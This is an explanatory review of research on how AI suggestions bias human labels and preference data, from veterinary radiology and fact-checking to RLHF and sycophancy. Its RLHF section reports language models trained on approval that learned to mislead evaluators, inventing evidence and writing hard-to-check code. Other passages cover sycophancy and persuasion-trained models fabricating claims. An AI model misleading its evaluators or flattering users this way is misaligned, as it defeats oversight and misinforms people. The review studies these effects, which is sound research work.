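Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays of 40 dogs and decide which of 33 possible findings were present in each image. An AI system gave every finding a confidence score and put a red triangle beside those that scored 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and triangles together with the X-ray. The other eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis, which they could then change.

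Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 71% of the findings it flagged, and those who diagnosed first reported 65%. The six-point difference is weak evidence by itself, because each figure has a standard error of about three points. Comparing flagged findings with unflagged ones wouldn't isolate the effect of the triangle, because findings with high scores are also more likely to be visible on the X-ray.

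Fogliato and colleagues therefore looked at findings close to the 60% threshold. A finding that scores 61% should be about as visible as one that scores 59%, but only the first gets a triangle. If radiologists report the first much more often, the triangle is the likely reason.

| Share of findings reported | AI output shown at once | AI output shown after a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 60–65% (triangle) | 48% | 40% |
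| Score of 55–59% (no triangle) | 20% | 25% |
| Difference | 28 points | 15 points |

The researchers then fitted a regression to findings at every score, which allowed for reports becoming more common as the score rose and estimated the additional jump at 60%. The jump was 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately and 11 points for those who diagnosed first. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01).

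The second group made their diagnoses before they saw a triangle and rarely changed them, so part of their jump probably had another cause. Perhaps the few findings just above the threshold happened to be clearer than those just below it. Both groups read the same images, so this would have affected them equally. The 13-point difference between the groups is therefore a better estimate of the effect of seeing the triangles early than the full 24 points.

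The eight radiologists who diagnosed before seeing the AI's output made 10,560 judgements and later changed 70, about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. In 47 cases they added a finding that the AI had flagged. Judging by these numbers, they had reported about 61% of the flagged findings before they saw the flags. If the other group would have reported the same share without the AI, the adoption rate on flagged findings was about 0.1 for radiologists who diagnosed first and 0.26 for those who saw the AI's output from the start. Both estimates are rough, given the standard errors.

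The timing mattered mainly for findings that did not need urgent care. Radiologists who saw the flags immediately reported 76% of the ones the AI flagged, compared with 65% in the other group. For critical findings, the shares were 67% and 65%. The gap was also larger for findings on which radiologists often disagree, which fits the evidence that people copy more on hard items. These comparisons are less reliable because the researchers chose them after seeing the main results.

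Radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately were about as accurate as those who diagnosed first. They were right on 91% and 90% of findings respectively, and the AI was right on 94%. An answer counted as correct if it matched the opinion of at least half of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled each image independently. On the findings with the most reliable labels, radiologists who saw the output immediately did slightly better than the others when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and slightly worse when it was wrong (62% against 66%).

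Diagnosing first did not take longer, at an average of 189 seconds per image compared with 191. But reading speeds varied so much that a study of 19 people could not reveal a modest difference. The guide *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* cites several studies in which radiologists read scans faster when they saw the AI's results immediately, and performed only slightly worse. In the 19-person study, the radiologists who diagnosed first called the tool useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% for the other group.

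### Later experiments on order

Later studies disagree on how much it helps people to commit to an answer before seeing the model's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is the closest follow-up. Seventy doctors worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4. Some saw its analysis first, and others entered their own answers before seeing it. Two doctors graded the final answers without knowing which group they came from.

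Doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% if they saw the AI's analysis after answering, and 85% if they saw it first. The AI alone scored 87%. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points), but on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. This would be expected if doctors who answer first are less likely to adopt the AI's advice and that advice is mostly good, but the trial measured the quality of answers, not how often doctors copied the AI.

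These doctors changed their answers much more readily than the veterinary radiologists. Among those who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. The system compared its answers with theirs and criticised each diagnosis, which probably made a disagreement harder to ignore than a red triangle. In the experiments that Berger and colleagues combined, people also answered first and switched to the AI's answer far more often than the radiologists did.

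*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) likewise found that pathology experts gave the AI's advice almost as much weight as their own earlier assessment, and that it influenced them more under time pressure. An expert can move an estimate partway towards the AI's, but a radiologist who has recorded a finding as absent must reverse that decision to agree with the AI.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the doctors' answers also seem to have influenced the AI in some cases, although it had instructions to ignore them. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's output included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. If a developer collects labels this way, the model's agreement with the supposedly blind first answer can rise because the model has seen that answer.

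*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) reports an experiment in which people followed the AI more if they answered once before consulting it. The 130 participants were given two well-known puzzles that tempt most people into a wrong answer. People with no AI were right 33.0% of the time, compared with 48.8% for those who could consult ChatGPT from the start and 66.7% for those who could consult it after a first attempt. The AI's answers were always correct, so accuracy equals agreement with the AI. The adoption rate was about 0.24 with immediate access, using the 33.0% accuracy of people without AI as the baseline, and about 0.46 after a first attempt, using the 38.5% accuracy of those first attempts.

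Participants had to click on a ready-made question to see ChatGPT's answer, and those who had first made their own attempt clicked about twice as often. The attempt may have made them more curious about the answer or less sure of their own. So the result doesn't show that committing first makes people more likely to copy an answer once they see it. Still, requiring annotators to answer first could lead to more copying in a labelling tool where help is optional. The experiment used only two puzzles and the AI was never wrong, so it can't show how people would treat bad advice.

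*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested how the order of information affects shopping decisions. The 278 participants read a product description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, in either order, and rated the product at each stage. The AI summary changed their opinions more when it came first, whereas the reviews had a similar influence in either position. Participants preferred the reviews and often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them, so asking raters whether a model swayed them is a poor check for contamination.

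Together, these experiments suggest that people are often less likely to adopt the model's judgement if they commit to their own answer before seeing it, though the size of the effect depends on the task and the interface. The first answer is useful even if the person later abandons it. If the software saves it, the developer has both a blind label and an exposed label from the same person for the same item, which some study designs rely on.

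### How much of a fact-checker's work raters see

A developer can also show raters some of the model's work without its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Crowdworkers judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to users. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It checked each sentence 50 times. Its final answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that reached that verdict.

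The labels treated as correct came from a separate group of people trained in fact-checking. Three of them rated each sentence, and the majority decided. Jain and colleagues describe no AI help at this stage, so these raters appear to have worked without seeing the AI's judgement. Their labels may still contain mistakes, and the AI could share some of them if the same unreliable web page misled both it and the raters.

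By this standard, the AI was right on 87.7% of sentences and the crowdworkers' majority vote on 80.6% (an appendix gives 84.7%). But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. Using the crowd's labels for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

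Ten separate groups then rated the sentences on which the AI was less confident. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different versions of the AI's output. The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the groups. The last column and the 45% figure are calculated from the reported results.

| What raters saw | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Labels that match the AI's verdict |
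|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% | 58% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% | 62% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% | 74% |

When raters saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they did much better on sentences the AI got right and much worse on those it got wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out, leaving a small overall gain that was not statistically significant. Seeing search results and evidence helped raters when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

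The difference is even clearer when the labels are used to measure the AI's accuracy. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences. Its measured accuracy would be 74% using labels from raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts, 62% using evidence-only labels, and 58% using blind labels.

Raters still followed the AI when it was wrong, even when they saw its confidence along with its reasoning and verdicts. Raters who saw only the overall verdict and the confidence were also significantly less accurate than unaided raters on cases the AI got wrong. The drop for the verdict alone was not statistically significant, but it was close enough that the result does not rule out harm. Showing search results without the selected quotations made no clear difference. Neither did a "debate" in which the AI argued for both answers, perhaps because raters had twice as much text to read and ignored it.

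Paying for accuracy didn't solve the problem either. The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. Without the AI's help, these raters correctly rated 67.1% of the sentences the AI got wrong, compared with 61.4% for raters without a bonus. But raters offered the bonus still repeated the AI's mistakes when they saw its reasoning and verdicts.

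Other fact-checking experiments suggest that a written explanation may mislead people partly because it makes them less likely to check the source. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' explanations with retrieved passages in experiments with 80 crowdworkers, who relied too much on explanations that were wrong. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people could open the documents behind an AI's verdict. They found the documents more useful than anything else on the screen, but used them less when they also had a written explanation.

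In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people received advice from an AI model while predicting incomes and whether offenders would commit another crime. Adding a language model's analysis of that advice did not significantly change their accuracy or how often they followed the advice.

Evidence-only labels are still not blind, because the AI chose which quotations to show. Raters who saw the quotations agreed with the AI's correct verdicts more often than raters who did not. Most of the changes seem to have been improvements, but an AI that selected one-sided evidence could mislead raters without stating a verdict. Jain and colleagues' results don't rule this out, because their fact-checker was meant to find the truth.

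### Why practice changed the result

Jain and colleagues next collected more evidence-assisted ratings so they could take a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, compared with 71.3% for the earlier crowd without help. Combining these labels with the AI's confident verdicts was 91.3% accurate, the highest in the study.

Evidence may not account for all of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3%, because people who had taken part in earlier rounds could join this one. In a later round, raters from the same pool were right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences without any help, up from 67.3%. That is close to the 75.1% that individual raters had reached with evidence, so practice could explain much of the improvement.

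By the later round, showing raters evidence no longer made a significant difference. Combining the AI's confident verdicts with the crowd's majority labels was 90.3% accurate when raters had no help and 90.5% when they saw evidence. Showing raters everything, including the AI's verdicts and confidence, now reduced their individual accuracy on the 280 sentences to 70.0%. As raters improved, they gained less from the AI's correct answers and lost more by following its mistakes.

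These comparisons don't follow the same individuals through every round, so weaker raters may have dropped out. Some of the practised raters had also seen the AI's output in earlier rounds and may have learned from it. Even if an interface worked before, developers should retest it as the raters and the model change.

### What it costs to hide the model's work

When an AI is more accurate than the raters, hiding its work can make the labels worse. The doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues scored seven to ten points higher with AI than without it. In the fact-checking study, blind crowd labels for every sentence would have been 80.6% accurate, about seven points below the AI's verdicts and almost eleven below the best combination. A developer who needs accurate labels to train a weaker model would lose a lot of accuracy by using only blind labels.

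Help can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, a review of lung scan studies, found that trained radiologists detected more disease when shown AI results, but also raised more false alarms. In two of the studies, sensitivity for lung cancer rose by 3 to 7 percentage points and specificity fell by 6 to 8. Whether that is an improvement depends on how common the disease is and how serious each mistake would be. In the fact-checking study, every form of assistance increased the time raters spent on each sentence.

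The benefit is much harder to claim when the labels are meant to test the AI. In the combination that reached 91.3%, the AI's verdict is the label for 1,638 of the 1,918 sentences. The AI would match all of those labels and roughly 60% of the other 280, for a score of about 94%, but its accuracy against the trained fact-checkers' labels was 87.7%. As in the earlier worked examples, more accurate labels can give a misleading measure of the model that helped produce them.

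Blind crowd labels would instead understate the AI's accuracy. If the crowd's majority is right 80.6% of the time and its mistakes are independent of the AI's, the AI would score only about 73%. Jain and colleagues avoided both problems by using trained people for the correct labels. Trained raters cost more, but blind expert labels are more affordable for a test set, which can be much smaller than a training set. Practice also raised crowdworkers' accuracy on the hard sentences by about as much as evidence had.

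Some teams show raters the model's labels even when they want to check the model. For *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators reviewed a language model's emotion labels for 40 short texts and agreed with 70% to 80% of them. The team then tried a blind round, but went back to showing the labels for another 160 texts. The agreement rate from the first round is weak evidence that the model's labels are reliable, because it counts any labels the annotators accepted but would not have chosen on their own.

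Regular use of AI could also make future blind labels worse. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, cites a study in which doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the same period could explain the drop. Trattner proposes having some people practise with an AI that gives its verdict first and others judge the evidence before seeing the verdict, then later testing both groups on new claims without AI. Early results from a two-wave study are inconclusive about whether the order affected people's later performance without AI.

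## Evidence from preference and approval labels

The labels used to train chatbots usually record a rater's opinion of the model's own answer. Because raters have to read that answer, they can be persuaded to rate it too highly, for instance when it contains a good argument for a wrong conclusion. Training on such ratings may teach the model to be persuasive instead of correct.

### Hurried evaluators and persuasive wrong answers

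*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares each of two small language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve coding problems.

Thirty-five freelancers judged the answers to the reading questions, with three minutes for each. They could see the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words), which few people can read in that time. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could write and run their own tests. For each task, the evaluators judged outputs from both versions of the model on 250 questions. They did not know which version they were judging, and nobody saw the same question twice. Wen and colleagues knew which outputs were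 correct because people without a time limit had determined the answers to the reading questions, and each coding problem came with a full set of tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, human judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
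| Reading, votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so a change in the number of mistakes can't explain the increase. In the first row, the evaluators' labels caught 59% of these mistakes before training and 35% after.

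The evaluators put at least as much effort into judging the trained models as the original ones. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained programming model than on those from the original. The trained reading model argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics not in the passage. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, and its faulty programs often passed every test an evaluator thought of.

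These evaluators had little chance to form their own view, and a factual answer has the most influence in that situation. Some would presumably have chosen the right option from the passage and question alone. Wen and colleagues did not report a comparison with people who answered without seeing the model's answer, so we can't calculate an adoption rate from their results.

### The dispute over how the models were trained

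In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems with the training. The software cut each passage off after 482 tokens before giving it to the model. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, without any of the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

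When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time. They then reran the Chatbot Arena reward setting with a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave both the model and the reward model the whole passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passage short again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not improve, but the fall in accuracy also depended on the older model or the way it answered.

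Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was deliberate, because real judges often can't check a long source either. Chandna and colleagues reply that Wen's paper never mentions this and presents the training as standard practice. They found a milder version of the problem in the programming task, where the software truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit could have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They did not rerun the programming experiment, the other reading setting or the human study.

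The criticism mostly doesn't affect the human results. The evaluators saw the whole passage and still accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. But the experiment no longer supports the claim that ordinary training produces models like these, and its figures probably overstate the effect in a well-built system. Chandna and colleagues still accept that rewarding approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness, and when these models were wrong, they misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that rewarding approval, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the effect.

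Two other papers are consistent with this result, though neither repeats the experiment. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating after this kind of training, a 48% increase, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language became more common. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models only for changing a listener's beliefs. Against a stubborn listener, a model went from inventing about one claim per game to more than six. That reward ignores truth completely, so this result shows the extreme case.

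### Whether raters prefer agreement

Researchers also worry that raters reward *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) checked this in three large human preference datasets. An AI grader scored how far each answer went along with the user's claims, and its verdicts matched human labels about 92% of the time.

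In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable, and much of the agreement was with users who were right.

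The datasets differed most when agreement was a mistake. For false claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. These differences weaken the common explanation that human feedback in general teaches models to flatter. The bias seems to depend on who rates the answers and what the developer asks them to judge.

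One possible reason is that Chatbot Arena's voters rate answers to their own questions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that this makes sycophancy worse, because a rater who shares the mistake in the prompt will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it. The Chatbot Arena figure fits their conjecture, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to test it.

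A rater who favours agreement with the user has not necessarily adopted the model's judgement, so these labels are biased but not contaminated in the sense used for suggestions. A reward model learns both kinds of bias in the same way, so the distinction makes little difference to its training.

### Annotators who defended a choice they had not made

Annotators may also hold the preferences they record only weakly. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted a psychology experiment in which people choose between two faces and then fail to notice when the researcher hands them the one they rejected. Fifty annotators each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and explained some of their choices on a separate page. For four of the pairs, that page showed only the answer they had rejected and told them they had chosen it.

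Annotators did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 annotators never objected. One annotator had preferred an answer linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, but when shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, praised it as specific and accurate.

A swap counted as noticed only if the annotator explicitly said the answer was not theirs, so the 91% includes people who had doubts but kept them to themselves. Some explanations drew on the answer the person had really chosen. Nine people who had not objected to any of the swaps described them in a later questionnaire.

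This experiment shows that a written reason is weak evidence that a label reflects the annotator's own judgement. An annotator who had followed an AI judge could probably explain that choice just as readily. The experiment can't show that a model's suggestion would have changed the annotators' choices, because no model suggested an answer and the swap came after they had chosen.

Using AI models as raters would not remove the problem. Wu also calmly told 15 AI judges that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine accepted this false claim in no more than 1.5% of cases, but four of the 15 were significantly more likely to accept it if they had given no reasons for their original choice. When someone instead named their choice correctly and urged them to reconsider it, 13 judges gave in a median of 91.4% of the time.

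### Why flipped labels are hard to see

Wu then measured how wrong labels affect a reward model by flipping a random share of the labels in about 160,000 human comparisons before training. The "reward signal" was the average difference between the rewards for the preferred and rejected answers on test comparisons with unflipped labels.

Halving that signal required flipping 16.3% of the labels for a reward model with 86 million parameters, and 32.6% for one with 2 billion. Ordinary accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the model scores the preferred answer higher, hardly changed. It fell by only 0.9 points with 10% of labels flipped, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would probably not notice the problem.

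Random flips move every preference towards 50%, but they don't reverse it unless more than half the labels are flipped. Suppose raters prefer a concise answer to a wordy one 55% of the time. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, the concise answer still wins 53% of the comparisons, so a reward model that learns this rate correctly will rank the two answers in the same order as before.

Contamination differs from random flips because its errors consistently favour one kind of answer. If the same raters see the choices of an AI judge that always favours the wordy answer, and they adopt its choice 20% of the time, the concise answer wins only 44% of the time. That changes 11% of the labels, about half as many as the random flips did, but it reverses the ranking. These figures are calculated, and Wu did not test labels with errors like these. The 16% and 33% therefore can't serve as safe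 limits for contaminated labels.

Wu's experiment with targeted flips is closer to contamination by the evaluated model. Wu flipped 30% of the labels, either on the pairs with the largest difference in reward or on those with the smallest. Flipping the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the clear pairs left most of it intact. Suggestions plausibly also have the most influence on close pairs, since raters copy them more on hard items. But Wu's evidence that weak preferences are easier to overturn comes from the AI judges, and the study did not measure how strongly the 50 annotators felt about each pair.

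Wu also let the damaged reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained with half its labels flipped did no better than random choice, as judged by the undamaged reward model. The damaged model's own scores for its picks still rose as it had more answers to choose from, so the process appeared to be working.

Errors in real labels may share a direction even without an AI judge. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent answers in two feedback datasets leaned systematically one way. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful.

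### What raters know and how they feel

What people are told about a model can influence how they rate it, even when its answers stay the same. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models. An introductory page described the model either accurately or as a better or worse one from the same company. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5. Participants then used the model to recreate an image, write a job-related message and invent funny acronyms.

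Before the tasks, people who had read the flattering description rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the unflattering one. After three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed. The description had no detectable effect on the quality of people's work, which depended on the model they were actually using.

Changes in people's ratings were also unrelated to the quality of their work. Ratings rose when the model had met or exceeded expectations and when people felt more confident working with it. The link with expectations is not very surprising, since people were judging how the model did in both questions. But overselling can backfire, because people who expected too much lowered their ratings as they worked.

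The study collected general impressions rather than choices between two answers, and the misleading information came from the researchers rather than from a model's output. It supports hiding the model's name and reputation from raters, as Chatbot Arena does while people vote, but it can't show how far preference labels would shift if raters knew the names.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that the rater's own condition could matter too, because people who spend long periods labelling distressing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional comfort. Its evidence comes mainly from content moderation, a related job with well-documented psychological strain. The paper has no measurements from people who compare chatbot answers. Testing its most direct prediction, that the preference grows with exposure, would require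 companies' private records.

The paper's arithmetic applies to any influence that raters share. If 20% of labels come from raters under strain, and strain makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the overall preference moves by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. Hiring more raters under the same conditions does not reduce that shift, and it adds less information than the number of raters suggests. With groups of 200 raters and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters provide only as much information as 48 independent ones. A shared AI judge could also shift the overall preference and reduce the information that additional labels provide.

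### How training enlarges a small bias

Model judgements can enter preference labels when human annotators consult language models. The annotation guidelines for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which built reward models from human and AI labels, included instructions for human annotators about using language models. The guidelines don't show how often annotators followed a model's opinion, and the best available evidence on that comes from the experiments on suggested labels.

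The step from labels to reward is mostly mathematics. As Shapira and colleagues point out, only comparisons between an answer with some feature and one without it can teach a reward model to value that feature. If raters choose the answer with the feature in a share P of these mixed comparisons, and the answers are otherwise equal, a reward model that fits the labels exactly gives it a higher reward by:

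ln(P / (1 − P))

In the ideal case, training then multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1. β is larger when training lets the model move further from where it started. This multiplies the odds that the model produces an answer with the feature by (P / (1 − P))^β.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that people favoured sycophantic responses about 50% of the time, while AI evaluators favoured them 75% to 85% of the time. Suppose raters see the choice of an AI evaluator that favours sycophantic responses 80% of the time, and they adopt its choice 30% of the time. If they otherwise favour sycophantic responses 50% of the time, they will choose them 59% of the time overall. The table starts with a model that gives sycophantic responses 20% of the time and includes the 3-point shift from the example about strain.

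| Raters choose the sycophantic answer | Difference in reward | Sycophantic answers after weak training (β = 1) | After strong training (β = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 53% | 0.12 | 22% | 45% |
| 59% | 0.36 | 26% | 90% |

A bias that would barely show in the labels can thus dominate the outputs. The calculation assumes that the answers differ in no other way and that training reaches its optimum. In practice, training stops short of the optimum and sycophantic answers often have other faults that lower their reward, so the last column shows a possible result rather than the one a developer should expect.

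Shapira and colleagues measured part of this process. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring response from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

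Direct experimental evidence therefore shows that the reward affects the output, and that the direction of the effect depends on the reward. It does not show how human labels affected these particular rewards, because the team did not examine the labels behind the reward models. A reward model can also add errors of its own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that reward models' preferences for features such as jargon and vagueness differed considerably from people's, so a biased reward does not prove that the raters were biased.

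### When raters label the trained model's answers

Developers often collect new comparisons of the trained model's answers and repeat the process. The raters then judge answers that training has already fitted to earlier raters' preferences. If mistakes in those answers are harder to find, as in the study by Wen and colleagues, the new raters will miss more of them than the earlier raters did. If the new raters also see the verdict of a judge trained on the earlier labels, the bias in those labels affects the new ones twice, through the answers and through the verdict.

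The bias may eventually stop growing. When 20% of a model's answers are sycophantic, 32% of randomly drawn pairs contain one sycophantic answer and one that isn't. That share is about 50% when 45% of answers are sycophantic, but only 18% when 90% are. Once nearly all answers share a fault, few comparisons remain that could either strengthen or correct it. Better raters would then have little opportunity to correct it unless the developer deliberately included answers without the fault.

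Experiments on repeated rounds partly support this account. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), a bias grew quickly over the first three rounds, more slowly in the fourth and much less in the fifth, when the new preference data had become less biased. But the quality of the answers also improved more slowly. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied repeated rounds using a large reward model in place of human raters. A simulated rater has fixed preferences, so it can't become more trusting, learn the model's habits or give in to a suggestion.

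None of these experiments showed an AI judge's verdict to some human raters, hid it from others, and followed both groups through several rounds of model training. Researchers have found that suggestions change labels, that hurried raters accept persuasive mistakes, and that training increases whatever behaviour is rewarded. It is an inference that these effects combine into a growing error in deployed chatbots, and the size of that error is unknown.

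## Datasets rescored or rechecked after the fact

Developers often use labels that other people collected. They can still check a result by scoring the same answers against a second, independent set of labels, or by sending some items back for review. Rescoring can show that a finding depends on whose labels the researchers used. Reviewing items makes the labels more accurate, but it can also raise a model's score above its true accuracy if the reviewers look only at items where the model and the labels disagree.

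### Knee X-rays scored against two sets of labels

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 Hungarian high-school students decided whether each of 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. Each student read the images twice, four weeks apart, once alone and once with an AI model's help. In the session with AI, students recorded a diagnosis before they saw the model's and could then change their own.

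The X-rays came from a public collection that grades the disease from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). The researchers used 25 images graded 0 and 25 graded 2 or higher, and left out grade 1, which marks doubtful cases. They had trained the model on other images from the same collection, and chose the 50 test images so that the model was right on 35.

The students matched the public labels 60.4% of the time alone and 65.3% with the model's help (p = 0.002). A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images again without seeing the public labels, the model's output or the students' answers. They placed 23 of the 50 images in grade 1. On the other 27, the students agreed with the panel 78.4% of the time alone and 80.8% with help, a difference that was not significant in the main analysis (p = 0.178). The 78.4% is barely above the 77.8% a student would have scored by always answering "diseased",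 because the panel called 21 of the 27 knees diseased.

The two comparisons differ mostly because they cover different images. This is clearest in the answers students changed after seeing the model's diagnosis.

| Images and labels | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50, public labels | 184 | 59 | 4.9 points |
| The 23 in grade 1, public labels | 116 | 26 | 7.7 points |
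| The other 27, public labels | 68 | 33 | 2.5 points |
| The other 27, panel's labels | 61 | 40 | 1.5 points |

Leaving out the doubtful images cut the gain from 4.9 points to 2.5, and switching to the panel's labels cut it to 1.5. The 1.5-point gain was barely significant (p = 0.046), so the model may have helped a little even when judged by the panel's labels. When the researchers kept all 50 images and counted the doubtful ones as all healthy or all diseased, they found no significant benefit either way.

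One possible explanation is that the model had learned the public collection's mistakes, so students who copied it received credit for repeating them. Baltay and colleagues looked for this and did not find it. The model matched the public label on 17 of the 28 images where the panel disagreed with that label (61%), and on 18 of the other 22 (82%). On five images that the collection graded as healthy and the panel graded as diseased, the model agreed with the panel three times.

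The researchers conclude that the gap arose because many of the images had no agreed answer, but the public labels counted one answer as right anyway. The model's help seemed most valuable on those images. It matched the public label on 15 of the 23, so students who followed it would usually have moved towards that label, whether or not the label was medically correct. But the researchers had fixed the number of mistakes the model made on the test images, so the study can't show whether the model and the collection share mistakes more generally.

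The study also can't show which set of labels is better. Agreement among the panel members was poor, with a kappa of 0.18 on the full scale and 0.38 on whether a knee was diseased. Their grades were more severe on average than the public ones. They settled disagreements by discussion, and sometimes gave different final grades to images that had received identical initial ratings. The study shows that the benefit of AI help changed depending on which of the two expert standards was used, but it doesn't show that the public labels were wrong.

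The choice of standard affected other findings too. The students accepted a mistake by the model in 15.6% of their final answers, according to the public labels. Leaving out the doubtful images reduced this to 11.4%, and switching to the panel's labels reduced it to 7.8%. More extraverted students were less accurate by the public labels, but the association reversed direction and was no longer significant by the panel's labels. Baltay and colleagues treat the personality results as a warning about small studies and draw no conclusion about extraverts.

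The adoption rate has an advantage here because it depends only on agreement with the model, not on which answers are correct. The students' final answers matched the model's 66.5% of the time, and they changed 243 of their 2,550 answers after seeing its diagnosis. If every change was towards the model, the copying model gives an adoption rate of about 0.22. Students changed 12% of their answers on the doubtful images and 7% on the others, which fits the evidence that people follow advice more when a task is hard.

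### Doctors who improved a model's answers

For some tasks, researchers can score the human answers, including answers people wrote while they could see a model's answer. OpenAI did this with medical conversations in its HealthBench benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria for judging the replies. GPT-4.1 then checked each reply against the criteria.

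Doctors who wrote replies without help scored lowest, while those who edited replies from OpenAI's September 2024 models scored higher than the models alone. By April 2025, unedited replies from the newer models GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than the doctors' replies.

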